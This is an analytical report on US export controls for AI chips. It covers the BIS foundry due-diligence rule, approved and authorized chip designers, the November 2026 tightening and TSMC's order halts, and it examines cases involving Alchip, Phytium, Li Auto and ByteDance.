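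An approved packaging company can make the same statement about chips it packages. BIS named 24 such companies in January 2025, including Amkor, ASE and Samsung. It also listed TSMC as a packager.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. BIS accepts that this estimate may be well above the true number. In a close case, the foundry can use standard design software to count the transistors in the layout file.

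At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of a 7-nanometre process, a 300-square-millimetre die reaches the ceiling of 30 billion. Two 200-square-millimetre dies in one package come to 40 billion, so a client can't stay under the ceiling by splitting the chip in two and joining the halves later. BIS reasoned that anything below the ceiling was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. To stay outside 3A090 altogether, a 300-square-millimetre data-centre chip has to keep its TPP below 1,600, about a tenth of an Nvidia H100's.

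At the same density, the 800-square-millimetre chip would have 80 billion transistors, too many for the foundry or the packager to clear it, even though its performance is within the limits. Only a statement from a designer BIS trusts could clear it. A client that uses a large die to keep performance density down therefore needs such a designer, unless it uses one of the oldest processes the rule covers. The design house's status is important because this is the sort of chip a Chinese client might commission.

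### Approved designers

BIS put 33 companies on the first list of approved designers, including Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Qualcomm, Intel, Nvidia and AMD. The list does not include Alchip, GUC or smaller design houses such as Socionext in Japan, Faraday in Taiwan and SemiFive in South Korea. Some of the listed companies have little to do with AI accelerators, such as Boeing, Raytheon and the payments company Block.

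The list also includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which are clients of design houses. Each of the ten working relationships counted earlier involves at least one approved company. The approved company is the client when Alchip works for Amazon or GUC works for Microsoft, and the design house when Broadcom works for OpenAI.

BIS may have added companies since, and it was still processing applications in April 2026. But in November, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, named MediaTek and Realtek as Taiwanese examples of approved designers. These were the same two Taiwanese companies as on the original list, which included no company from mainland China.

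BIS and other agencies chose the first companies after reviewing their export control records, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and headquarters locations. Newcomers have to apply. An applicant describes its owners and any links to governments or armed forces, and lists the advanced chips it expects to design and the uses it knows of. It must keep records and let American officials inspect its premises. BIS won't consider a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, because Chinese authorities or clients might press it to give foundries false information.

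The promise to allow inspections may be the most useful part of the application for an official who wants to use design houses as gatekeepers. It would let BIS look at a client's specification in an office in Taipei or Hsinchu, where the agency otherwise has little power. Applicants must state how the chips will be used, but the application doesn't explicitly require their clients' names. The original 33 companies didn't have to apply, so it isn't clear that Broadcom or Marvell has made the same promise.

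Approval also affects chips that do exceed the limits. A licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies move these chips between approved places for development, production or storage without a separate licence, if the recipient isn't Chinese. Under the January 2025 text, a 3A090.a chip qualified only if an approved or authorized company had designed it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the exception when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The exception could matter to any design house that sends accelerators to a packager or warehouse in Malaysia, because those shipments now need a licence or an exception.

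### Authorized designers, vetting and reports

Alchip and GUC can use the second category, authorized designers. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the countries that cooperate closely with the United States on export controls. It can't be located in China or have a Chinese parent, and it must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Alchip's parent is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the test concerns headquarters, and Alchip's is in Taipei.

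The foundry has to complete a vetting form for each authorized designer, with 21 yes-or-no questions. Most are about signs of a shell company:

- Does the company lack a website, or use an email address without its own domain name?
- Do public records contradict what it says about its business?
- Do its managers or technical leaders also work for an organisation on a US screening list?
- Is it ordering more chips than a company of its size should need?
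- Is it paying above the market price, or paying through an unrelated company in another country?

A "yes" is a warning sign until the foundry resolves it. Sophgo would have failed the question about Chinese headquarters. If Sophgo and its parent had been based elsewhere, the question about quantity might have been the best chance of catching it, since it ordered about $500 million of wafers.

That question is much less useful for a design house. Large orders are normal for GUC, which buys wafers for many clients, and GUC plainly isn't a shell company. An official would want to know who is behind each order. The form covers this only indirectly, with questions about whether any other party to the transaction is in China and whether the designer has refused to answer questions about end users. A foundry that doesn't ask about the client can answer "no" to both. GUC's case is also awkward because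 TSMC, which fills in the form, is GUC's largest shareholder.

Every quarter the foundry sends BIS the form, the designer's contact details, and the names, model numbers and quantities of the chips it sold to that designer. The report for August to October was due on 30 November. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because few of them can make these chips, while there are far more designers and packagers. It estimated 1,704 additional submissions taking 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each, which is too little time to investigate a company's owners.

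The regulation requires these reports to cover chips that are in 3A090.a or that the foundry has to presume are in it. It isn't clear whether a chip still belongs in the report once the designer's datasheet has taken it out of that category. If it doesn't, BIS would receive no count of the slower chips, including any that a design house designed to stay just under the limits for a Chinese client.

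The other gap is that the quarterly reports don't have to cover approved designers. BIS can learn from them how many chips TSMC makes for Alchip, but not how many it makes for Broadcom, an approved designer with by far the largest share of the custom accelerator business. If Alchip is approved, the reports on it will stop too. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that foundries must keep vetting approved designers and reporting what they find, but the regulation's reporting section doesn't require this. An official who wanted information about Broadcom's clients would have to request it.

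### The deadline and the doubtful year

BIS meant the authorized category to be temporary. It was to be open to every qualifying designer until 13 April 2026, and after that only to companies that had applied for the approved list. A few days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process the applications.

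BIS estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions, which is how companies apply, and 20 more approved designers. If BIS had not already added any, the list would grow from 33 to 53. BIS may have expected to turn many applicants down, but the gap between 75 and 20 could equally reflect slow processing or requests from packagers, which use the same procedure. Twenty approvals would be enough to cover Alchip, GUC, all the smaller houses named earlier and some ordinary chip designers.

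After 31 December an applicant stays authorized for only 180 days, but it's unclear when that period starts. The regulation, read literally, counts from the day the company submitted its application. A house that applied in March 2026 and is still waiting would then lose its status at the start of the new year, while one that applies on 31 December would keep it until the end of June 2027. BIS's summary of the extension seems to give all applicants 180 days after the deadline, which would be more sensible. A house that loses its status can still have chips made, but the foundry could no longer rely on its datasheets.

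For much of this period it was also unclear whether the whole rule was in force. The presumption matters only if a chip in 3A090.a needs a licence, and the worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce. A foundry could have concluded that it could send unpackaged dies to an unknown designer outside China without any of the checks. Moolenaar raised this in his August 2026 letter. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule, but he worried that they might stop, or might use this argument in their defence if BIS caught them.

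Moolenaar proposed that BIS either publish guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or repeal the AI Diffusion Rule properly and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers. He also asked for a briefing by 31 August on whether BIS had found any diversion caused by foundries ignoring the rule.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did some of what Moolenaar asked. It repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the presumption in the same document, so the presumption has clearly not lapsed. But BIS also repealed the worldwide licence requirement, and its summary doesn't mention a separate one for foundries. If there is none, a foundry that can't overcome the presumption for a chip has to treat it as a 3A090.a chip, but can still send it without a licence to a country such as Japan, unless the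 buyer has a Chinese parent. The foundry would then have to find out who owns the buyer, the step that went wrong with Sophgo.

The tighter rules affect the two routes based on transistor counts. As 이 explains, neither is now available if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia or another country that the United States treats as a security or weapons risk. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Chips from these designers now need a statement from an approved or authorized designer. Small and medium-sized designers without approval had been the main users of the other routes.

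A Chinese designer, unlike a Singaporean one, can't apply for approval. It can't be authorized either, so the foundry needs a licence for any logic chip it makes for such a company at 16 nanometres or below, however slow the chip is. If the company's finished chip is safely below the performance limits, it may need no licence on its own figures, but the foundry isn't allowed to rely on those figures.

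According to 이, the aim was to stop Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia from having AI chips made in South Korea or Taiwan by keeping transistor counts under the ceiling. The worry is reasonable, since ten chips each with a tenth of an H100's performance add up to one H100, at least in raw arithmetic. But to address it, BIS gave up its own test for telling AI chips from ordinary ones, and chips for phones and cars fail the new test as readily as accelerators do.

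### TSMC stops some orders

TSMC almost immediately told staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences, according to two people cited in a Reuters report that The Straits Times published on 20 November. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, as long as their chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it was aware of the new rules and would comply. Samsung also told Chinese customers it was pausing shipments of some processors during licence applications, according to DIGITIMES's *美國商務部禁令生效 台積電、三星同步暫停對中客戶出貨部分晶片* (2026).

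According to a source with direct knowledge of the matter, cited in the same report, some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters couldn't establish under what arrangements. The old rule's transistor routes are one possible explanation, because a Chinese company could use them for a 7-nanometre die of up to about 300 square millimetres, even with HBM. If so, these companies weren't necessarily evading export controls, since BIS had decided in January 2025 that such dies were too small to worry about.

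The pause went beyond AI chips and China. TSMC is also holding some orders from designers in other countries while it checks them, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026). Carmakers and consumer electronics companies still use many 14- and 16-nanometre chips, and neither a low transistor count nor the absence of HBM now guarantees that an order will go through. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphones, televisions and cars among the products at risk.

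Financial analysts in Taiwan nevertheless expected little effect on the island's chip industry, according to 三立新聞網's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看*. They thought the main short-term problem would be uncertainty over supply-chain checks, and that TSMC and the packaging company ASE would benefit from their good compliance records. SkyeChip, a Malaysian chip design company, also expects no material impact, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*. Alchip's exposure is probably small too, since most of its revenue comes from North America.

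The episode is good evidence for monitoring foundries rather than design houses. Within about a day of BIS publishing a rule, two foundries had stopped work for a whole class of customers, including some whose chips BIS would never have heard of. No list of design houses could have done that. It is weaker evidence of how well a foundry can judge an individual order, because TSMC stopped the orders based on who the customers were and didn't need to work out what their chips could do.

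### Who counts as the designer

Since November, much has depended on who designed a chip, which can be hard to determine for custom chips. BIS added five definitions to the regulations in January 2025, including ones for foundries and packagers, but none for "designer". The April 2026 extension changed only the dates. Nvidia is clearly the designer of its own GPUs. But if a client writes the specification and the logic, and a design house supplies the links, draws the layout and orders the wafers, either could reasonably be called the designer.

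BIS explains that it won't list a company that has never designed, assembled, tested or packaged a chip and has no credible plans to, because such a company can't attest to the performance of chips it didn't work on. A client that gives GUC only a list of requirements would be in much the same position, so GUC would be the natural company to sign the datasheet. The argument for GUC is weaker if the client designed the logic and GUC only laid it out.

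In its quarterly reports, a foundry must also name the designer of each chip it sells to an authorized designer. That would be redundant if the buyer were always the chip's designer, so BIS apparently foresaw that one company might order a chip that another had designed, as happens under a turnkey contract. BIS didn't say whose datasheet the foundry may accept in that case.

BIS's purpose is a reason to focus on the client, since it wanted to make it much harder for Chinese companies to get controlled chips by ordering through someone who would misstate the specifications. If any approved design house could vouch for any client's chip, a Chinese company could get past the presumption by hiring one. Broadcom does have every reason to state a chip's performance correctly on the datasheet. An honest datasheet probably wouldn't defeat the performance controls, because they don't forbid a Chinese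 company to have a chip that is below the limits. But the November rule suggests that BIS no longer wants to let Chinese-designed chips through merely because they are small, and it would be odd to let them through because a design house had drawn the layout.

For most known projects, who counts as the designer has little practical effect. Amazon's and OpenAI's accelerators go mainly to American data centres, which need no licence, and in each case either the client or its design house has approval. The question matters more for an unlisted start-up in Singapore. If the start-up counts as the designer, it needs approval before TSMC can make even a modest chip for it without a licence. If it can hire Marvell and have Marvell count as the designer, it can skip the application, which gives BIS another reason to care how well Marvell checks its clients.

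It is also unclear whether approval covers subsidiaries. Marvell has engineers in several countries, including China, but only the parent company is on the approved list. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so companies can still ask it to settle both points.

TSMC's guidance already requires staff to look closely at a customer's location, parent company, major shareholders, packaging provider and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders that come through subsidiaries or intermediaries, including ones in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. A Taiwanese design house that orders wafers for a Chinese client is an intermediary in that sense, even if BIS would accept it as the designer. TSMC can therefore refuse the order on its own judgement. The client would then have to use an older process, wait for a licence that BIS would probably refuse, or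 take the design to another foundry.

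## Projects for Chinese clients that were stopped

In April 2021 Alchip stopped all work for its largest customer, a Chinese processor company called Phytium. This is the best-documented case of a design house losing a Chinese client to US export controls. In January 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that Alchip had failed to get permission for a driver-assistance chip it was developing with the carmaker Li Auto. In November 2024 TSMC had told Chinese customers that it would stop making their most advanced chips, which affected clients with and without a design house.

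| Client and chip | Design house's role | US measure | First to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phytium: server and PC processors | Alchip did the final stage of design and dealt with TSMC | Entity List, April 2021 | US government | Alchip halted production within days, but Phytium went on selling processors |
| Alibaba, Baidu and others: advanced chips | Not public | Order to TSMC, November 2024 | US government, after a report from TSMC | TSMC stopped production at 7 nanometres and below unless Washington gave permission |
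| Li Auto: 5-nanometre driving chip | Alchip developed it with Li Auto | Limits on AI computing power, exact rule not public | Not public | Redesign and probably delay |

### Alchip and Phytium

Nakashima and Shih reported in *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021), a Washington Post article, that Phytium's processors ran a supercomputer that simulated hypersonic missiles in flight. The computer belonged to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which is led by a major general. Scientists at the centre named Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips in papers they published in 2018 and 2019, which is good evidence that the centre used them. The papers don't discuss weapons. For the missile work, the Post relied on former American officials and Western analysts, many of them anonymous. According to Taiwan News, TSMC denied the story and said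 it knew of none of its products going to a military user.

Phytium designed its chips with American software. Alchip then did the final stage of the design and dealt with TSMC for Phytium. The chips were general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators, and BIS didn't set limits on AI chips until October 2022.

Alchip's chief financial officer, Daniel Wang, told the Post that Phytium had said its clients were civilians and had signed an agreement that its chips weren't for military use. Public records gave Alchip reason to doubt this. One of Phytium's founding shareholders was the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a laboratory of the National University of Defense Technology. The United States had put both institutions on the Entity List in 2015. Alchip had mentioned work with "China's National Supercomputing Center" in a 2018 press release.

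This case is evidence against relying on design houses as gatekeepers. Alchip knew the client, had worked on the chip and was in direct contact with the foundry, yet it accepted a written promise from the client, which supplied 39 percent of its revenue in 2020. The trade was legal, however. An analyst quoted in the Post said that TSMC couldn't have explained to shareholders why it was giving up legal business in China, and Alchip would have had the same difficulty.

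The US Bureau of Industry and Security put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List on 8 April 2021, the day after the article appeared. The article can't have been the only cause, because officials in the first Trump administration had prepared to list Phytium in late 2020 but ran out of time. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says the seven had bought American goods for activities that supported China's armed forces or weapons programmes, but gives no evidence about any one of them. Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in a statement the same day that supercomputing was vital for developing modern weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones.

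From then on, anyone sending Phytium an item covered by US export law needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. But BIS didn't apply the foreign direct product rule to Phytium, as it had to Huawei, so the listing alone didn't bring chips made in Taiwan under US law. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Phytium could still buy from TSMC, according to Caixin.

On 13 April, Alchip announced that it had halted shipments and put all planned production for Phytium on hold, although it did not yet know whether US export law covered the chips. According to Reuters' *Taiwan says its chip firms will adhere to new U.S. rules* (2021), it was still collecting documents so that its American lawyers could work this out, and it promised to get a permit if it needed one.

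TSMC apparently stopped too, though the evidence is thinner. Feng and Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that TSMC had suspended new orders from Phytium, but they relied on one unnamed person, and TSMC wouldn't confirm it. The China Project's *Alibaba’s silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles*, published some months later, treats the suspension as a fact and says TSMC had no legal duty to stop but did so because making chips for weapons research looked bad. Either company could have ended the work alone, and it isn't clear which moved first.

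Alchip's shares lost 34 percent in four trading sessions, according to Taipei Times (2021). The company expected to lose as much as a quarter of that year's revenue but forecast growth of at least 20 percent. It had 35 design contracts, and its chief executive told investors it had no spare design capacity. That weakens the industry's warnings about cost, at least for a design house with other clients waiting.

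Phytium survived as well. At first it had to draw on a stockpile of 7-nanometre chips, according to SCMP's *US-China tech war*. By December 2024 it claimed to have sold more than 10 million processors, according to TrendForce's *China’s Phytium Hits 10 Million CPU Sales* (2024). It had delivered only 1.7 million in 2019 and 2020 combined, so it probably sold most of the 10 million after the listing. Unless the stockpile was enormous, someone kept making its chips after the listing. Phytium also had a protected market, because the Chinese government keeps American processors out of its own computers.

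### TSMC's halt in November 2024

In the Phytium case, BIS named the client and left the companies in Taiwan to decide what to do. In November 2024, after TSMC dies were found in Huawei's AI processors, the US government gave its order directly to TSMC.

TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese customers that from 13 November it would stop making their most advanced chips (7 nanometres and below). It would need explicit permission from Washington to continue making them for any of these customers. This account comes from *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, a summary of press reports by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Reuters had described the restriction more narrowly, as applying to AI accelerators and GPUs, so a Chinese phone chip made with the same process may not have been covered.

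Any design house preparing a Chinese accelerator for TSMC would also have had to stop, because the order depended on the chip and the customer's nationality, which hiring Alchip didn't change. The number of such projects isn't public. The summary names several Chinese companies that relied on TSMC, including Tencent and ByteDance, but no design houses.

The two Taiwanese houses described their exposure as small. TrendForce's *Trump’s Tariff Storm Spurs Taiwan’s ASIC Firms to Seek Refuge* (2024), citing a Commercial Times article published two weeks after the halt, says GUC's main Chinese clients used older processes, mostly for consumer products. GUC had no Chinese customers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) designs. Alchip expected only about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue to come from China and saw no need to take risks there.

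Both companies wanted American clients and had a strong incentive to play down their Chinese ones. Still, GUC's revenue grew by 36 percent in 2025, so whatever it lost was small compared with its growth. Alchip was still looking for work with Chinese makers of electric cars, because it thought cars were less politically sensitive.

### Li Auto's driving chip

In January 2025, Commercial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Li Auto and Alchip had developed a driver-assistance chip called Schumacher for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The companies had planned to tape it out at the end of 2024. Alchip's application failed because of US restrictions on AI computing power, and the chip went back for redesign, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan’s Alchip Adjusts Chip Design for Chinese Automakers to Meet U.S. Standards* (2025). TrendForce doesn't say who rejected the application or what Alchip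 had asked for.

A car chip can exceed a limit meant for AI because it does much the same work as a data-centre accelerator. It runs neural networks on signals from cameras, radar and other sensors, and most of that work is the multiplying and adding that total processing performance (TPP) measures. The limit for chips outside data centres is a TPP of 4,800, which equals 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second (600 TOPS).

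Car companies wanted more than that. According to TrendForce, chip makers considered about 800 TOPS the leading level for driving chips. If that figure is for dense 8-bit arithmetic, such a chip has a TPP of 6,400, a third above the limit. TrendForce gives no figure for Schumacher.

Exceeding the limit doesn't rule out a sale, because car chips qualify for the notification exception. Alchip's application may have been a notification that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected, or it may have been a request for the permission TSMC had needed since November. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule is a less likely explanation, because BIS published it on 16 January 2025, after the planned tape-out date and only five days before TrendForce's article.

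But the redesigned chip would have had to satisfy that rule. At 5 nanometres, the ceiling of 30 billion transistors limits the die to well under 300 square millimetres. A larger chip would have needed a statement from Alchip, because Li Auto, as a Chinese company, couldn't provide one. The simplest way to get below the performance limit would have been to remove arithmetic units and put two chips in each car.

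Li Auto now has a 5-nanometre driving chip, the Mach M100. It unveiled the chip on 12 May 2026 with a stated speed of 1,280 TOPS, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The chip had already entered mass production, according to ChinaEVHome's *Li Auto CEO Says In-House Chips Face ‘Money-Burning’ Criticism* (2026). At 8 bits, 1,280 TOPS gives a TPP of 10,240, more than twice the limit. The true TPP could be 5,120 if Li Auto counted the speed gained by skipping zeros or used 4-bit numbers, but that is still above the limit. So if TSMC makes the M100, somebody probably got a licence or used the notification exception.

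The M100 may be the redesigned Schumacher, but the dates are hard to reconcile. Automotive World reported that Li Auto finished M100 prototypes in the first quarter of 2025. Wafers take months to make, so the design probably went to the foundry before the end of 2024, when Schumacher was supposed to tape out. Either the M100 is a different chip, or the refusal held up only part of the project, or one of the reports has its dates wrong.

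Alchip's part in the M100 is also uncertain. Internet Info Agency (2026) says Li Auto developed the chip entirely by itself, with a team of 200 engineers handling everything from the architecture and compiler to functional safety. It doesn't list physical design, Alchip's speciality, among the team's tasks. According to Quartr, Alchip told investors in March 2026 that its automotive business in China had overcome "geopolitical challenges" and begun mass production, with a next generation in development. Quartr doesn't name the client. The timing fits Li Auto, and if Li Auto is the client, the refusal delayed the project but didn't end it.

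Other Chinese carmakers also got advanced chips. BYD has a 4-nanometre driving chip in mass production, and three of these chips together deliver more than 2,100 TOPS, according to SCMP. That is about 700 TOPS each, or a TPP of 5,600 at 8 bits. Nio has introduced a 5-nanometre chip. Carmakers still depended on outside foundries for such chips in August 2026, as Huang noted in *China’s in-house auto chip push could reshape costs* (2026). The November 2026 rule may therefore hurt them more than the earlier rules did.

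### China's share of revenue

Alchip now depends much less on China than it did in 2020, when Phytium alone accounted for 39 percent of its revenue. In 2024, all its Chinese clients together accounted for 10 percent and North America for 86 percent, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2026), which describes the change as a strategic shift away from China.

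Alchip's sales to China may not have fallen in dollar terms. Phytium's 39 percent of revenue in 2020 was about $97 million, while China's 10 percent in 2024 was about $162 million. Unless Alchip's other Chinese clients spent more than $65 million in 2020, its sales to China were higher in 2024 than before the United States listed Phytium. China's share fell so far because Alchip's total revenue grew more than sixfold, mostly from American orders for AI chips.

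The 39 percent fall in Alchip's revenue in 2025 is an even worse measure of the effect of export controls, because Alchip had failed to win its biggest customer's orders that year, as Taipei Times reported. Controls may have contributed a little. Alchip had warned that delays in driver-assistance revenue would hold back sales, and the Schumacher refusal could explain those delays. North America's share of revenue slipped to 78 percent, so China accounted for at most 22 percent, and probably less, because Alchip also has clients elsewhere.

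GUC relied on China far more. In the first nine months of 2024, China was its largest market at 33 percent of revenue, ahead of the United States at 29 percent and Japan at 15 percent. But the export controls then in force barely affected GUC, because its Chinese clients were buying ordinary chips.

The November 2026 rule could change that, depending on how many of GUC's Chinese clients use processes of 16 nanometres or below.

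Revenue by country would be an even less reliable guide for Broadcom and Marvell. Both also sell network chips, and a chip shipped to an assembly plant in China may end up in an American company's server.

### Where the work stopped

The rules that applied in these cases were all American. According to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), Taiwan still didn't treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime in June 2026, although officials were considering much stricter controls. After the Phytium listing, Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, had said that Taiwanese companies would follow the key criteria of the US rules. Alchip's decision to stop therefore had political support at home, but no Taiwanese law seems to have required it.

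Work stopped at the foundry or shortly before the design reached it. TSMC ended production for its Chinese AI customers in 2024, and Li Auto's chip ran into trouble just before tape-out. Alchip could have turned Phytium away years earlier, before anyone had paid for masks or wafers, but it kept Phytium as a client until the US government named the company. Alchip then acted within days and went further than the law clearly required. A design house may therefore drop a client quickly once officials identify it, but Alchip's record gives little reason to expect a design house to identify such a client on its own.

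That record may be unfair to design houses, because it leaves out the clients they quietly refused. If Alchip turns away a Chinese start-up after one meeting, neither company has a reason to announce it, and Alchip's remark about unnecessary risks suggests that it does turn some away. It could also drop a client worth 2 percent of its revenue without anyone noticing. The Phytium case became public in such detail partly because Alchip is listed and had to explain itself when its shares collapsed.

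Nor can the record include disguised orders that nobody has noticed yet, as was true of Sophgo's orders for Huawei until October 2024.

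## Chips designed for ByteDance to stay under the limits

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, can't buy Nvidia's best accelerators, and Huawei and other Chinese suppliers can't fully make up the difference, according to DoNews's *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. Since 2024 news agencies have linked ByteDance to three design houses: Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek. The idea was to design chips that stay within the US performance limits, so that ByteDance could buy them legally. None of the reporting suggests that anyone hid the client or lied about a chip, as Sophgo allegedly did for Huawei.

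Whether this obeys the limits or gets around them depends partly on technical details that the companies haven't published.

### The reported projects

Most of the information comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg or the South China Morning Post. The table gives the status they described at the time.

| Reported | Supplier | Project | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Broadcom | 5-nanometre AI processor, to be made by TSMC | In design, not taped out |
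| May 2026 | Qualcomm | Millions of accelerators | Agreed |
| May 2026 | Qualcomm | Volume production of ByteDance's own chip | Agreed |
| June 2026 | Qualcomm | Custom design work, possibly for video chips | Talks, nothing signed |
| June 2026 | Qualcomm | ByteDance's own CPU | Under way, due in early 2027 |
| October 2026 | MediaTek | Custom chips for data centres | Advanced talks |

Two people told Reuters that the Broadcom chip would comply with US export restrictions and that TSMC wasn't expected to start making it in 2024, according to The Edge Malaysia's version of the story. ByteDance and Broadcom didn't respond to requests for comment, and TSMC declined to comment. The project was unusual, even if it was legal, because no Chinese and American companies had publicly announced a joint chip at 5 nanometres or below since the 2022 export controls.

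It is unclear what happened to the chip. Claims in 2025 that ByteDance and Broadcom had suspended it rest on weak sources. The timing would fit a suspension, because TSMC's November 2024 halt for Chinese AI customers would have covered the chip unless the US government gave permission. But Broadcom may have obtained that permission, and ByteDance could be one of the two custom accelerator clients that Broadcom hasn't named.

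Bloomberg reported a much larger deal in May 2026. According to The Next Web's summary, *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design*, Qualcomm would sell ByteDance millions of chips to run its AI agents, with deliveries growing through 2026 and 2027, and would help ByteDance bring its own chip to volume production. Qualcomm declined to discuss the details.

The Next Web reports that ByteDance had already completed its own design, but also that the chip was still being engineered to stay within the limits. Both could be true if ByteDance had finished the logic but not the layout. The layout determines the die area and affects the clock speed, which are two of the factors in whether a chip needs a licence.

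On 24 June 2026, Reuters reported that Qualcomm was in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance. The chips would use some technology from Alphawave, a high-speed link specialist that Qualcomm bought for about $2.4 billion, according to *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026). One of the story's four sources mentioned video processing units, with mass production by the end of the year. ByteDance might also consider other partners, according to *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (InfoQuest, 2026), a Thai summary of the same story.

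Six months is too short to design an advanced chip from scratch, so if the date is right, work on the video chip must have been well under way. The chip may even be the one from the second part of the May deal. A video processing unit mostly compresses and converts video, which TikTok has in enormous quantities, and may do too little AI arithmetic to come near the limits.

Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Nikkei Asia that the company would bring all four product lines in its Dragonfly data-centre range to China, including custom accelerators designed to stay below the US thresholds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips*. China supplied 46 percent of Qualcomm's revenue in 2025, nearly all of it from smartphone chips.

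Counterpoint Research says Qualcomm announced both parts of the ByteDance deal, the chip sales and the work on ByteDance's own design, after its investor day in June. That would make the deal the only project in the table that a company has confirmed. But Counterpoint's description closely matches Bloomberg's story from May, on which Qualcomm had declined to comment, so Counterpoint may be loosely retelling that story. Counterpoint also calls the chips "off-the-shelf". If they are, ByteDance's largest known order isn't for a custom chip, and Qualcomm is acting as a design house only in its work on ByteDance's own design.

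*ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance is also working with Qualcomm on a CPU, partly to secure foundry capacity. A CPU is a general-purpose processor and normally does far less arithmetic than an accelerator.

The MediaTek deal was the least settled of the larger ones. Bloomberg reported on 15 October 2026 that an agreement was close, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this (Manoj, 2026, *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres*). The companies hadn't decided how many chips MediaTek would supply. According to DoNews, ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest custom chip client, after Google's parent, Alphabet. On 4 December, *MediaTek’s AI bets diverge across markets* (Peddie, 2026) described MediaTek's cloud chip business as growing, though Google's orders alone could explain that.

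MediaTek has a strong reason to want the contract. It expects about $2 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 and is aiming for about $12 billion in 2027, which would be 15 percent of an $80 billion market.

### Comparing the chips with the limits

None of the reports gives a total processing performance (TPP) or a die area for any of these chips. "Within the limits" can mean either that a chip is outside entry 3A090 altogether or that it is in the lower category, 3A090.b, and qualifies for the notification exception. On a die of 800 square millimetres, a chip outside 3A090 can have a TPP of just under 2,400, while one in 3A090.b can reach about 4,700, so a report that a chip is legal leaves its speed uncertain by a factor of about two.

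The only published detail is that Broadcom's design uses a 5-nanometre process, which is enough to estimate how much performance ByteDance would give up. Nvidia makes the H100 on a process of the same generation and reaches a TPP of about 15,800 on a die of 814 square millimetres, a performance density of roughly 19. A large chip must stay below 3.2 to fall outside 3A090, so Broadcom's chip could have only about a sixth of the H100's performance per square millimetre.

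Designers could fill the rest of the die with memory, which keeps data close to the arithmetic units and can make a model run faster. Memory on the logic die counts towards the area in the density calculation, so adding it also lowers the chip's performance density.

### How many permitted chips equal one leading accelerator

The table compares three hypothetical data-centre chips with the H100 and with Google's Ironwood TPU, whose TPP is about 36,000. The number of chips needed to match each accelerator's TPP is that TPP divided by the chip's, rounded up.

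| Hypothetical chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Chips to match one H100 | Chips to match one Ironwood | Silicon to match one H100 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, outside 3A090 | 1,590 | 100 | 10 | 23 | 1,000 |
| Large, outside 3A090 | 2,320 | 800 | 7 | 16 | 5,600 |
| Large, with notice to BIS | 4,700 | 800 | 4 | 8 | 3,200 |

BIS applies no density limit below a TPP of 1,600, so a client can pack the arithmetic tightly on small chips and match an H100 with several of them, using only slightly more silicon than Nvidia does. Connecting the chips is difficult because a 100-square-millimetre die is only about 10 millimetres across, which leaves little room along its edges for the circuits that reach memory and neighbouring chips.

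The number of chips matters much more than any of these ratios. A million of the large unlicensed chips would have a combined TPP of 2.32 billion, as much as 147,000 H100s or 64,000 Ironwoods. Bloomberg's sources spoke of millions of chips from Qualcomm. The actual chips could be slower than the hypothetical one, especially if they are meant for running small models cheaply.

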